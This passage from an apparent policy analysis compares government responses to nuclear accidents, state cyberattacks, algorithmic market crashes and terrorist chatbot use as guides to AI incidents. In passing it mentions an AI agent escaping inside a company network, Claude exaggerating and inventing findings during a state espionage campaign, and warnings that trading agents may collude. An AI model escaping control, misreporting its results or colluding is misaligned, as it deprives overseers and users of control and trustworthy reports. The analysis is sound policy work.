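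Chernobyl probably did not cause all of this decline. Reactors take years to build, so those that opened in the late 1980s had been ordered much earlier, and GAO notes that orders had already begun to fall early in the decade, partly because of Three Mile Island. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023) found that much of the slowdown in democracies came from longer construction delays, which could affect even plants ordered before Chernobyl. The paper also found a larger slowdown in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves.

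Rival energy industries may have used the Chernobyl accident to their advantage. In the United States, Makarin and colleagues matched donations to members of Congress with 37,203 individual voting records from 1979 to 2014. Members who received more from fossil-fuel companies were more likely to oppose nuclear power after the accident, but not before it. The donors may have chosen politicians who were already changing their minds, so this does not prove that the money changed votes. British members of parliament sponsored by mining unions also spoke against nuclear power more often after the accident. They did not speak more often about other safety issues, so a general concern for safety is a less likely explanation.

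### Different responses to Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and a tsunami then flooded most of its backup generators. Three reactors melted down. A commission appointed by the Japanese parliament called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. This was regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the firms it is meant to govern. The nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, although Japan had joined the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, which requires the two roles to be separate.

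In September 2012 Japan set up a more independent Nuclear Regulation Authority. The following year it issued stricter standards that reactors had to meet before they could restart. The first reactor restarted in August 2015. Japan stopped its whole fleet for a time but did not abandon nuclear power.

Other countries learned of the same accident at the same time but reacted in very different ways:

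| | Share of electricity from nuclear power in 2010 | Politics before the accident | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Germany** | About a quarter | Strong anti-nuclear movement and Green party | Closed eight of 17 reactors in 2011 and the last three in 2023 |
| **Italy** | None | Voters had turned against nuclear power after Chernobyl, but the government wanted to return to it | Voters blocked the return in a referendum |
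| **Switzerland** | About 40 per cent | Long-running disputes and several referendums | Decided against new reactors but let existing ones run |
| **France** | About three-quarters | Broad support among the main parties | Tested and reinforced its reactors |
| **United States** | About a fifth | Support from leaders of both main parties | Required more emergency equipment and approved new reactors in 2012 |
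| **China** | About 2 per cent | One-party state with a large building programme | Paused approvals, inspected its plants and resumed in 2012 |

Germany's decision to abandon nuclear power after Fukushima owed a lot to party politics. A government of Social Democrats and Greens had passed a phase-out law in 2002, and Angela Merkel's coalition delayed the phase-out in late 2010, less than six months before the accident. Merkel suspended the oldest reactors within days of the accident. Two weeks later, the Greens won enough votes to lead the government of Baden-Württemberg, a state that Merkel's party had governed since 1953. In June 2011, parliament approved a new phase-out by 513 votes to 79, even though the government's reactor safety advisers had found German plants better protected against floods and power cuts than Fukushima.

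Dependence on nuclear power helps to explain why France kept its reactors, but not why Germany and the United States, which drew similar shares of their electricity from it, made opposite choices. Ukraine is a better example of dependence outweighing fear. The Chernobyl disaster happened there, yet the country gets more than half of its electricity from nuclear plants, according to the Kennan Institute. In 2016 The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown* described plans to extend the lives of Ukraine's ageing reactors.

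Public opinion alone is also a poor guide to policy. Makarin and colleagues cite polls in which American support for nuclear energy fell from 62 per cent in 2010 to 44 per cent in 2016, but the government did not close reactors in response. Cheap gas may have contributed to the fall in support. In Finland, the share of people with a positive view of nuclear power dropped from 35 to 22 per cent immediately after Chernobyl, but parliament approved a new reactor in 2002. Public fear seems to have mattered most where a party or movement already wanted to close reactors.

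Every country reacted to the same accident, so neither its type nor its severity can explain why only some of them closed reactors, which favours the rival hypothesis. The type of incident still determined the subject of the response, since nearly all of these governments reviewed the safety of their reactors or their plans to build more. With so few countries, it is hard to separate the effect of party politics from that of earlier opposition to nuclear power, especially in Germany, where the anti-nuclear movement helped to create the Green party.

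The international response to Fukushima was weaker than the response to Chernobyl. Ten days after Fukushima, IAEA head Yukiya Amano said that the emergency framework reflected "the realities of the 1980s", according to the Diplomatic Courier's *Fukushima, Chernobyl, and UN-Sponsored Nuclear Safety Reforms*. Switzerland later proposed a binding amendment on reactor design to the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety. It failed to win enough support, and in 2015 members adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

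### How far the comparison with AI goes

A reactor stays in one place, and inspectors can confirm that it has stopped. There were also only about 390 nuclear power plants in the world in 1986. An AI model can be harder to shut down. Anyone who obtains its weights can copy them, so stopping one copy of a rogue agent may leave others running. The comparison with nuclear power works best for the largest training projects, whose data centres a government can find, and worst for open-weight models.

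Nuclear accidents are also hard to hide from neighbouring countries. Swedish instruments detected Chernobyl's radiation before the Soviet Union admitted the accident. If an AI agent escapes inside a company's network, the main evidence may be the company's own records. Outsiders may learn about the escape only if the company tells them, as OpenAI did in 2026, or if the agent reaches someone else's systems. A notification treaty for AI would therefore rely more on the honesty of companies and governments, unless it gave inspectors access to those records.

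Rivalry makes it harder to be that honest about AI incidents. After Chernobyl, reporting a reactor fault embarrassed a government but gave its rivals little they could use against it. A full account of how an AI agent escaped could reveal what the developer's best model can do, or how to repeat the attack. A country that paused AI development after an accident might also fear losing its lead, whereas Germany gave no other country a military advantage by closing its nuclear power stations.

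Nuclear regulators have had more time to learn as well. Safe reactors depend on decades of trial and error, shared information and staff training, according to *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025). Makarin and colleagues estimate that approving a new plant in the United States takes six to seven years, before any construction. AI developers release new models far more often, so an agreement that took as long to negotiate as the 1994 convention could be out of date before it came into force.

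## Cyberattacks attributed to states

Unlike a reactor accident, a cyberattack by another state gives a government a foreign culprit to punish. Governments have responded with criminal charges, sanctions, expulsions of diplomats, covert operations and negotiations, and have sometimes done very little.

### Four attacks from 2014 to 2020

The United States was a victim of all four of these attacks, and its responses varied widely:

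| | Damage | Public attribution | Main American response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sony Pictures (2014)** | Thousands of computers disabled, company data stolen | To North Korea, in under four weeks | Sanctions two weeks later, charges against a programmer in 2018 |
| **Office of Personnel Management (2015)** | Background-check files on 21.5 million people stolen | China named as "leading suspect" two months after discovery | No formal accusation by the Obama administration; the agency's director resigned |
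| **NotPetya (2017)** | About $10 billion worldwide, by a White House estimate | To Russia, after nearly eight months | Sanctions a month later, charges against six Russian officers in 2020 |
| **SolarWinds (2020)** | Nine federal agencies and about 100 companies spied on | To Russia, four months after discovery | Sanctions, ten diplomats expelled, security rules for suppliers of federal software |

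The Sony hackers destroyed data and threatened the film studio's staff and the cinemas that showed its films. The FBI publicly blamed North Korea, citing similarities to earlier North Korean malware, but withheld some evidence to protect its sources (U.S. Department of Justice, *Update in Sony Investigation*). *Sony Hacking* (Levine, Thomas and Cloherty, 2014) described such a public accusation as rare. President Obama promised a "proportional response", and on 2 January 2015 he imposed sanctions on three North Korean organisations and several individuals (Sillers, 2015, *Obama imposes new sanctions on North Korea in response to cyberattacks*). Officials described these as the first American sanctions for a cyberattack on a US company (Dwyer, 2015, *President Obama Sanctions North Korea After Sony Cyberattack*).

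The theft from the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps the US government's staff records, arguably did more lasting harm to national security. But it was espionage against a government, which American officials regarded as normal. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, said the United States would have done the same given the chance.

Espionage is sometimes punished, though. In the SolarWinds attack, Russian intelligence hid malicious code in software updates that about 18,000 organisations installed, then spied on a small fraction of them. President Biden responded with sanctions and expulsions. The difference in response suggests that the culprit's identity mattered, since sanctions on China would have put far more trade at risk. This evidence is weak because the two cases involved different presidents and the SolarWinds attack also compromised many private companies.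 The sanctions that followed NotPetya and SolarWinds also punished Russia for interfering in elections, so it is unclear how far either set was a response to the cyberattack.

In December 2015 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which encourages companies to share information about threats with the government. Versions of the bill had been before Congress since 2011, and supporters used both the Sony attack and the personnel breach to argue for it. The act did little about the weak security at the agency whose personnel files were stolen.

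### How often states retaliate

Most known cyber operations between rival states do not lead to a cyberattack in return. In *The Myth of the Cyber Offense*, a 2019 paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen examined 272 operations between 2000 and 2016. About a third of them, 89, drew cyber retaliation within a year. In 54 of those cases the retaliation was minor, such as defacing a website. Twenty-five of the other 35 involved American counterattacks against repeated Russian and Chinese intrusions. That leaves ten cases, under 4 per cent of the total, in which another state retaliated with more than a minor cyberattack.

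These figures leave out sanctions, criminal charges and other responses outside cyberspace, so they do not show how often states respond at all. They also leave out retaliation that nobody has discovered, so a government that secretly hacks back will appear restrained.

Later data show a similar pattern. Ryan Maness, Valeriano and their co-authors described an expanded dataset for the Modern War Institute at West Point, covering 433 incidents between 2000 and 2020. Espionage made up 61 per cent of them, simple disruption 28 per cent, and attacks that damaged or destroyed systems 10.7 per cent. No incident scored above six on a severity scale from one to ten (mass deaths). The victim made a political concession in only 2.8 per cent of cases.

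After a destructive Iranian cyberattack on its government systems in 2022, Albania expelled Iran's diplomats and considered invoking NATO's mutual defence clause. Albania was hosting an Iranian opposition group and did not expel it in response to the attack.

States can also use cyberattacks to avoid military conflict. When Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, the United States attacked a computer system that Iran used to plan attacks on oil tankers, but launched no air strikes. The Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019) calls such operations "offramps" from military conflict. It describes a survey experiment in which 3,000 adults in the United States, Russia and Israel advised a fictional country in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. The experiment varied whether the crisis began with a cyber incident and whether participants could choose a cyber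 response. Jensen and Valeriano, who ran the experiment, concluded that the option of a cyber response made military force less likely.

*De-escalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology*, by Valeriano and Jensen, describes the most direct evidence on incident type, an experiment by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider. Americans were less willing to support military retaliation for a cyberattack than for other attacks, even when they thought the attacks were about equally severe. This supports the hypothesis that the type of incident determines the response, at least for public opinion, but it does not show whether people would react differently to a cyberattack carried out by AI.

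Valeriano and Jensen attribute much of governments' restraint to what they can lose by using a cyberweapon. An attack can reveal hidden access to a rival's network that was useful for spying, and the method may not work again once the victim has studied it. Cyberattacks are also easy to deny, which lets both sides back down without embarrassment.

Some researchers warn that a government that finds an intruder in its power grid cannot easily tell whether the intruder is gathering intelligence or preparing an attack, and may respond as if an attack were coming. They also note that the data cover a period when no cyberattack caused mass deaths, so they provide little evidence about what would happen after one that did.

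### The 2015 understanding on commercial espionage

In September 2015, Obama and China's leader, Xi Jinping, promised that their governments would not hack foreign companies to steal trade secrets to benefit their own firms, or knowingly help anyone else do so. *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm* (Burke, 2021) explains that the United States distinguished this kind of theft from spying for national security, which it accepted as legitimate. The understanding would therefore not have prohibited the theft of the U.S. government's personnel files.

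American pressure on China had been growing for more than a year. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with economic espionage, the first such charges against employees of a foreign government. In April 2015 Obama gave himself the power to impose sanctions on hackers, and by late summer newspapers reported that he was preparing to use it against Chinese companies. The Council on Foreign Relations said the threat of sanctions seemed to have worked, but asked whether China had merely acted tactically to protect the summit.

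The two governments also agreed to help each other investigate cybercrime and to set up two high-level working groups and a hotline. Two months later, the leaders of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, adopted almost the same wording on commercial theft. Burke doubts they would have done so without the US-China agreement.

Chinese intrusions did fall, but the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi met and reached their agreement. FireEye, an American security company, tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. Its report *Redline Drawn* (2016) identified 262 successful intrusions between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. Lawfare estimated from the report's chart that active intrusions dropped from 60 or 70 a month in 2014 to fewer than ten a month from autumn 2015.

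The agreement may have reinforced the decline but cannot have started it. FireEye suggests three other causes: Xi's reorganisation of the Chinese military, public exposure of Chinese hacking, and American pressure. Xi was also cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own purposes, and these may have included hackers working for private profit.

In the nine months after the agreement, FireEye still saw 13 groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. Not every intrusion broke the agreement, because some of the data, such as navigation technology, had both military and commercial uses. To tell whether an intrusion broke it, an investigator would need to know what China did with the data.

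By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking its 2015 agreement on espionage. The US Trade Representative did so in a report that prepared the way for tariffs, while the State Department would say only that it was "monitoring" compliance (Mitchell, 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*). Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency also thought China was violating the agreement, but said the number of attacks had fallen dramatically, according to the South China Morning Post's *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?*.

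Some of the apparent fall in numbers could reflect better concealment. The Strategist's *Hacking for ca$h* says that responsibility for commercial espionage moved from China's army to its Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were reportedly much better at avoiding detection. It also found that China had clearly or probably broken its agreements with all three countries the article examined.

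Burke gives several possible reasons why the understanding weakened. China may never have meant to keep it, or Xi may have considered it a personal promise to Obama that ended when Donald Trump took office. The two leaders also never defined the boundary between commercial and national security espionage. The Trump administration blurred it further by treating economic security as part of national security, which gave China an excuse to do the same.

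The understanding still reduced tension for a while. A year after the summit, the Council on Foreign Relations observed that the dispute had become much less intense and that Russia now dominated the American debate on cybersecurity.

### The campaign that used Claude

In mid-September 2025, the AI company Anthropic detected hackers using its model Claude to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded against a handful.

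Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. This figure describes how the labour was divided, not how much more effective AI made the attack. The hackers chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as deciding what data to take. They also had to check Claude's results, because it exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them.

Anthropic banned the accounts, warned the affected organisations and shared what it knew with the authorities. The House Homeland Security Committee asked the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify at a hearing that December. Congress was examining the AI company as well as the foreign hackers because the hackers had used the company's tools.

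A private company made this attribution. When the FBI blames a foreign government, the president comes under pressure to act, but officials are freer to stay quiet about a company's accusation, particularly if they are negotiating with the accused country on other matters. The campaign was also espionage with few confirmed victims. The American response to the much larger personnel breach of 2015 gives little reason to expect heavy retaliation for espionage, whether or not the spies used AI.

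### The Binance theft

On about 29 October 2026, hackers stole more than $6 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea two days later, according to The Korea Times' *FBI says N. Korea responsible for over $6 bil. crypto theft from Binance* (2026). The FBI had taken more than three weeks to blame North Korea in the Sony case.

The FBI identified the hackers as TraderTraitor, a North Korean operation it already knew well. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI, the Secret Service and the tax authority published addresses the thieves were using and asked the industry to block transactions with those addresses. By then the hackers had spent days moving the money through thousands of apparently automated transactions. American agencies consider such thefts a major source of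 money for North Korea's weapons programmes (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*).

People disagree about how much AI contributed to the attack. According to Binance's investigation, which Futurism covered in November 2026, the attackers spent months preparing, which included sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post (November 2026, "Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says") that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. The tool belonged to Binance, so on Segal's account the lesson is more about how companies protect the AI systems they use than about what AI can do for an attacker.

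### AI or the culprit

An earlier theft makes it possible to separate the effect of AI from that of the culprit. In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion from another cryptocurrency exchange, Bybit, in a case where AI was not a prominent issue. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor within five days, published a list of addresses and asked the industry to block them. It responded almost identically to the Binance theft, which was four times as large and involved an AI tool.

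The comparison suggests that the culprit and the kind of crime determined the first response, and that AI made little difference. It covers only one pair of cases and only the first few days, so it cannot rule out a different response later. It also does not cover attacks in which AI plays a much larger part.

A punishment's usefulness also depends on which state it targets. North Korea was already under heavy sanctions in 2014, so new ones cost the United States little and probably changed little for North Korea. Blocking stolen money is more useful against such a country because it makes theft less profitable. China is a major trading partner, so the threat of sanctions gave the United States more leverage in 2015, but imposing them would have cost both sides more.

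The use of AI changed who could respond. Anthropic could cut off the hackers because they were using a model on its servers. It could not have stopped them from using a downloaded open-weight model. An attack with such a model might therefore lead to restrictions on open weights, even if the public blamed a foreign state.

### Retaliation or restraint

Supporters of a tougher approach can cite the 2015 understanding, which China accepted only after the United States had brought charges and threatened sanctions. FireEye thought these measures, which many Americans had expected to fail, may have led China to reconsider its methods. In 2018 the US military's Cyber Command went further, calling for "persistent action" against rivals inside their own networks. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that American operations had included a digital strike on Russia to prevent election interference.

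A similar argument supports developing AI faster at home. Anthropic says that the abilities that made Claude useful to the hackers also make it crucial for defence, and that its investigators relied on Claude to analyse the evidence. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the point is sound because a country that stopped developing such models would still face attackers who had them.

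Export controls are meant to slow a rival's progress by denying it advanced chips. They might limit the models that China can train, but they would not have prevented the 2025 campaign, because the hackers used an American model. Requiring domestic companies to check their customers' identities would have been more relevant, but an angry public may be less interested in such a rule than in punishing China.

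Valeriano and Jensen argue for restraint. Only 11 of the 272 operations they studied, 4 per cent, produced even a temporary concession, and all 11 also involved other pressure, such as sanctions, diplomacy or military threats. Hacking back by itself therefore rarely changes a rival's behaviour. They warn that attacking first could frighten a rival into doing the same, and they recommend stronger defences, more sharing of intelligence with allies and only limited cyber operations.

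AI could weaken some of the reasons states have shown restraint so far. If a model can quickly find new ways into a network, a government loses less when it uses up an old one. Agents that attack and respond within seconds would also leave officials less time to work out what an intruder wants. These changes would make a hotline and agreed limits more valuable than they were in 2015, but would also increase each side's fear of falling behind.

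Governments would find a promise not to use AI in cyberattacks harder to check than the 2015 promise. FireEye could count intrusions without knowing how the hackers divided the work. Anthropic could estimate the AI's share of the work only because it had records of what Claude did. If a state ran its own model, the suspected government would hold those records.

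## Market crashes involving automated trading

A market crash, unlike a cyberattack, may have no culprit, but regulators can halt trading without finding one. Automated trading deepened the American crashes of October 1987 and May 2010, and in August 2012 faulty software nearly destroyed Knight Capital, one of the country's largest trading firms.

### How automated trading deepens a fall

Many investors give their trading programs similar instructions, such as selling when a price drops to a set level. A small fall can therefore make several programs sell at once. Their sales push the price down further, which makes more programs sell. The firms that normally stand ready to buy may withdraw, because they cannot tell whether the fall reflects news they have missed. With fewer buyers, each sale lowers the price more.

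Suppose a share costs $100 and each sale of 1,000 shares lowers the price by $1. Ten firms own 1,000 shares each. The first firm's program sells all its shares when the price reaches $99, the second's at $98, and so on down to $90. An outside investor sells 1,000 shares. The price falls to $99 and the first program sells, which lowers the price to $98, so the second program sells. After all ten programs have sold, the price is $89. The investor's sale would have lowered the price by $1 on its own, but with the programs it lowers it by $11. If half the buyers withdraw at $95, so that each later sale lowers the price by $2, the price ends at $83.

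A pause in trading can prevent further automated sales. If trading stops at $95 and a new buyer agrees to buy the fifth program's shares at that price, the other five programs never sell. But a pause only delays a fall that reflects real bad news, and some investors may rush to sell before the pause begins.

### Market-wide halts after October 1987

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by 508 points, or 22.6 per cent, according to the *Working Group Staff Report on Circuit Breakers*. Many large funds were using portfolio insurance, a strategy in which they followed a computer model and sold index futures (contracts whose value follows a share index) as share prices fell. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the underlying shares, which spread the selling to the stock exchange.

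President Reagan appointed a task force under Nicholas Brady, a banker and former senator. It delivered its report on 8 January 1988 after 60 days of work (Reagan's statement, Reagan Library, 1988). The report found that portfolio insurance had contributed to the crash (Los Angeles Times commentary, 1988). It recommended a single federal agency to oversee the financial markets, price limits, and coordinated trading halts. Many Wall Street traders thought these proposals too radical, according to *Panel Proposes Single Agency to Oversee Wall St* (Los Angeles Times, 1988).

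The government adopted the idea of trading halts but not the single agency. In May 1988 a working group of existing regulators proposed halting trading if the Dow fell by 250 points. Robert Kirby, a member of Brady's task force, called this too timid. He wanted to start with something like a 15-minute halt after a 100-point fall, so that halts would become routine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Circuit Breaker’ Proposed to Limit Markets’ Volatility*. The exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers in October 1988, a year after the crash. These halted trading in shares and in the futures and options linked to them at the same time, so sellers could not move to a market that was still open.

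Some members of Congress wanted to curb computer-driven trading. The Market Reform Act of 1990 let the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, restrict certain trading practices when markets were extraordinarily volatile. It also let the SEC require large traders to identify themselves, but the SEC did not adopt a rule to do so until 2011, after another crash.

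### Single-share limits after 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow dropped nearly 1,000 points in minutes before recovering (FOW, *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*). The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, concluded that one firm's large sale of index futures had set off the crash, though others dispute how much the sale mattered. In the statement *Crash Cart* (2010), CFTC commissioner Chilton put the sale at 75,000 contracts worth more than $4 billion. Chilton saw no single culprit, because investors were already nervous about Europe's economy and buyers were scarce.

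The firm's program sold at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. High volume usually means there are plenty of buyers. That afternoon, high-speed trading firms were passing the same contracts back and forth, which raised the volume without adding many lasting buyers. The program therefore sold faster as the market weakened. Futures prices began to recover after the exchange's system automatically paused trading for five seconds, but some shares kept falling, and a few traded for a cent.

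The market-wide circuit breakers did not stop trading, because the market as a whole had not fallen far enough. When the final report appeared, Schapiro and Gensler (2010) recalled in *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* that SEC and CFTC staff had published preliminary findings 12 days after the crash. On 10 June the SEC approved five-minute pauses for any share in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, whose price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes.

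Price bands replaced these pauses from April 2013. Exchanges now refuse trades too far above or below a share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the limit is 5 per cent during most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses. Regulators also lowered the thresholds for market-wide halts, which now begin when the S&P 500 falls by 7 per cent.

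Investigators spent months piecing together the crash from separate exchanges' records. In July 2012 the SEC required the exchanges to build a single record tracking every order from placement to completion. Arguments over cost, design and data security delayed it, and brokers began reporting to it only in 2020.

### Knight Capital and controls on trading software

In late July 2012, Knight Capital installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers. On 1 August, old code on the eighth server kept sending unwanted orders for about 45 minutes. Knight traded more than 397 million shares and lost over $460 million, according to the SEC. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them.

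The market access rule of 2010 already required brokers to control the risks of the orders they sent to exchanges. The SEC had proposed it four months before the May 2010 crash. Knight paid $12 million in the first case brought under the rule, according to Seward & Kissel's *SEC Fines Knight Capital $12 Million*.

In November 2014 the SEC adopted Regulation SCI, which requires exchanges, clearing houses and large trading platforms to test their systems, keep backups and report serious failures. Knight's breakdown was one of several technology failures that led to the regulation, but the regulation doesn't cover brokers like Knight. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers, then withdrew the proposal in 2025.

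Two other measures came closer to regulating the software itself. Since 2017 FINRA, the American brokerage industry's own regulator, has required people who design trading algorithms at its member firms to pass an exam and register. The CFTC proposed in 2015 to let officials inspect trading firms' source code without a subpoena. Firms objected that this would endanger their trade secrets, and the CFTC dropped the plan in 2020.

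Europe adopted broader rules on algorithmic trading. Germany passed a law on high-frequency trading in 2013, and the EU agreed a directive, MiFID II, the following year. Under MiFID II, firms must test their algorithms, limit the orders the algorithms can send, tell regulators that they trade this way, and be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Exchanges must have circuit breakers and be able to identify orders that algorithms generate. The European Parliament had also wanted to require orders to stay open for at least half a second, which would have slowed high-speed trading, but the final law left this out.

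### Fast pauses and slow records

The simplest measures arrived first, because exchanges could add a pause to their existing systems. Measures that required new databases or agreement among many governments took much longer:

| Event | Measure | Time until adoption | Time until it took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **October 1987** | Market-wide circuit breakers | 12 months | 12 months |
| **May 2010** | Pauses for single shares | 5 weeks | 5 weeks |
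| **May 2010** | Price bands | 25 months | 35 months |
| **May 2010** | Consolidated record of trades | 26 months | About 10 years |
| **May 2010** | MiFID II | 4 years | 7 years 8 months |
| **August 2012** | Regulation SCI | 27 months | 39 months |

MiFID II is only partly a response to the 2010 crash, because the EU was already due to review its earlier directive.

After all three events, existing financial regulators wrote technical rules for their own sector. Even the politicians who wanted tougher action targeted trading practices, and few people called for restricting powerful computers in general. The political climates of the two crashes were very different. Reagan's administration was wary of new regulation, while in May 2010 Congress was completing the Dodd-Frank Act, a sweeping financial law written after the 2008 crisis. Both crashes still led to trading halts, which supports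 the hypothesis that the type of incident determines the response.

The rival hypothesis explains some of the details. Regulators had proposed the market access rule before the 2010 crash, and the large-trader rule used a power that Congress had granted twenty years earlier. The 2010 and 2012 events did little lasting harm to the wider economy, so they are weak evidence of how policymakers would respond to a trading crash in which millions of people lost their jobs or savings.

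### Official warnings about AI trading

Older trading programs follow instructions their designers wrote. AI agents could devise their own strategies, so a firm may not know how its agent will behave in a panic. If many firms use similar models, their agents may react to the same news in the same way. The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 advised regulators to consider new circuit breakers for markets where AI trades.

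In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, found that authorities were at an early stage in tracking AI's risks to finance, according to The Star's *AI’s growth leaves financial regulators struggling to catch up* (2025). British members of parliament accused the Bank of England of a "wait and see" approach and asked for stress tests of AI-driven market shocks. Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the accusation in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), replying that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, although this could change quickly. Breeden said the Bank would keep rules that apply to every technology and continue to review them.

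Breeden (2026) said in a June speech, *Agents of change*, that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, which limits the damage trading agents could have done by then. The Bank of England is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding, in which traders copy one another or react alike. Breeden also raised the possibility of circuit breakers or kill switches that would stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

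The warnings became more specific in November, when Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said that trading agents might collude, amplify price swings and reduce the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). The committee then examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) added that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them.

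So far the international response has been guidance. In July 2026 the FSB presented 12 practices for financial firms in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), but did not intend them as an international standard. Firms should also set clear triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval, according to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). Breeden doubts that a person can realistically approve every action. The EU's AI Act, which covers the whole economy, lists credit scoring as a high-risk use but does not list trading.

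AI has already affected prices in other ways. In May 2023 an apparently AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread online, and American share prices briefly dipped. In early 2026, according to Breeden's letter, fear that AI would disrupt software companies contributed to a fall in their shares.

The fall in AI companies' shares in late 2026 also had a different cause from a crash driven by AI trading. The Bank of England attributes recent market volatility partly to repeated swings in how much investors expect AI companies to earn. Investors were unsure how quickly companies would build data centres and how much of the spending on AI would pay off. Regulators who want to prevent such a fall would look at borrowing and share valuations. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that large technology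 firms will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. Trading programs can still amplify a fall that began with investors' doubts.

### When a crash might lead to wider rules

A crash that caused losses in several countries would involve more governments, but financial regulators would probably still handle it. Governments responded to the 2008 crisis, which automated trading did not cause, with financial regulation. They created the Financial Stability Board, and many countries adopted stricter rules for banks. Scholars still argue over whether governments write good financial laws in a crisis.

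A crash could affect AI developers more directly if many trading firms relied on the same model. Britain's Treasury can already address this risk by designating a technology supplier as critical to the financial system, which gives financial regulators power over the services the supplier provides to banks and other firms. The MPs wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud companies by the end of 2026. It had designated no suppliers by April. Designation would let regulators demand more reliable services but not decide which models a company may train.

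If payment systems failed, shops could not take cards and employers could not pay wages, so the harm would reach people who own no shares. Public anger would probably grow faster than after a fall in share prices, and governments might demand backup systems well beyond the stock exchanges. Breeden has asked whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions in an emergency, as Ukrainian banks have prepared to do since 2022. Such a requirement would still be a rule for banks, unless investigators blamed an AI model for the failure.

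A crash is most likely to lead to rules on AI models themselves if people suspect an attack. In August 2026 the Financial Stability Board (2026) called the effect of frontier AI on cyber risk its most immediate AI concern, and its chair, Andrew Bailey, asked governments to support the safe release of models. PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability* interprets this as a call to impose safety controls earlier, on developers, rather than leave banks to contain the risks. Concern about hacking, rather than trading, therefore already gives financial regulators a reason to support rules on AI developers.

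An attack on a market does not always lead to wider rules. In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. The Dow fell by about 140 points and recovered within minutes. Twitter strengthened its login security, and in 2016 American prosecutors charged members of a Syrian hacking group, but the government did not ban trading programs that react to news.

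In the first hours of a crash, officials may be unable to tell an attack from a software fault. After the 2010 crash, the preliminary report found no evidence of hacking or terrorism, which left the matter with financial regulators. If investigators could not rule out a foreign attack as quickly after an AI-driven crash, security agencies and legislators would have time to propose their own measures.

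## Terrorist misuse of open-weight models

No publicly known attack in 2025 or 2026 has involved an open-weight model the attackers had downloaded. Attackers have consulted AI chatbots, but those that investigators or researchers named ran on a company's servers. The case for restricting open weights therefore rests on what such models could make possible.

### Attackers who consulted chatbots

On 1 January 2025 an American soldier shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck just before it exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, injuring seven people. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information already available online, along with warnings. The FBI regarded the case as a suicide, not terrorism. That May, a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killed the bomber and injured four other people. Prosecutors said the bomber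 had researched explosives with an AI chat program, but they did not name it, so it is not publicly known whether the model was open or closed.

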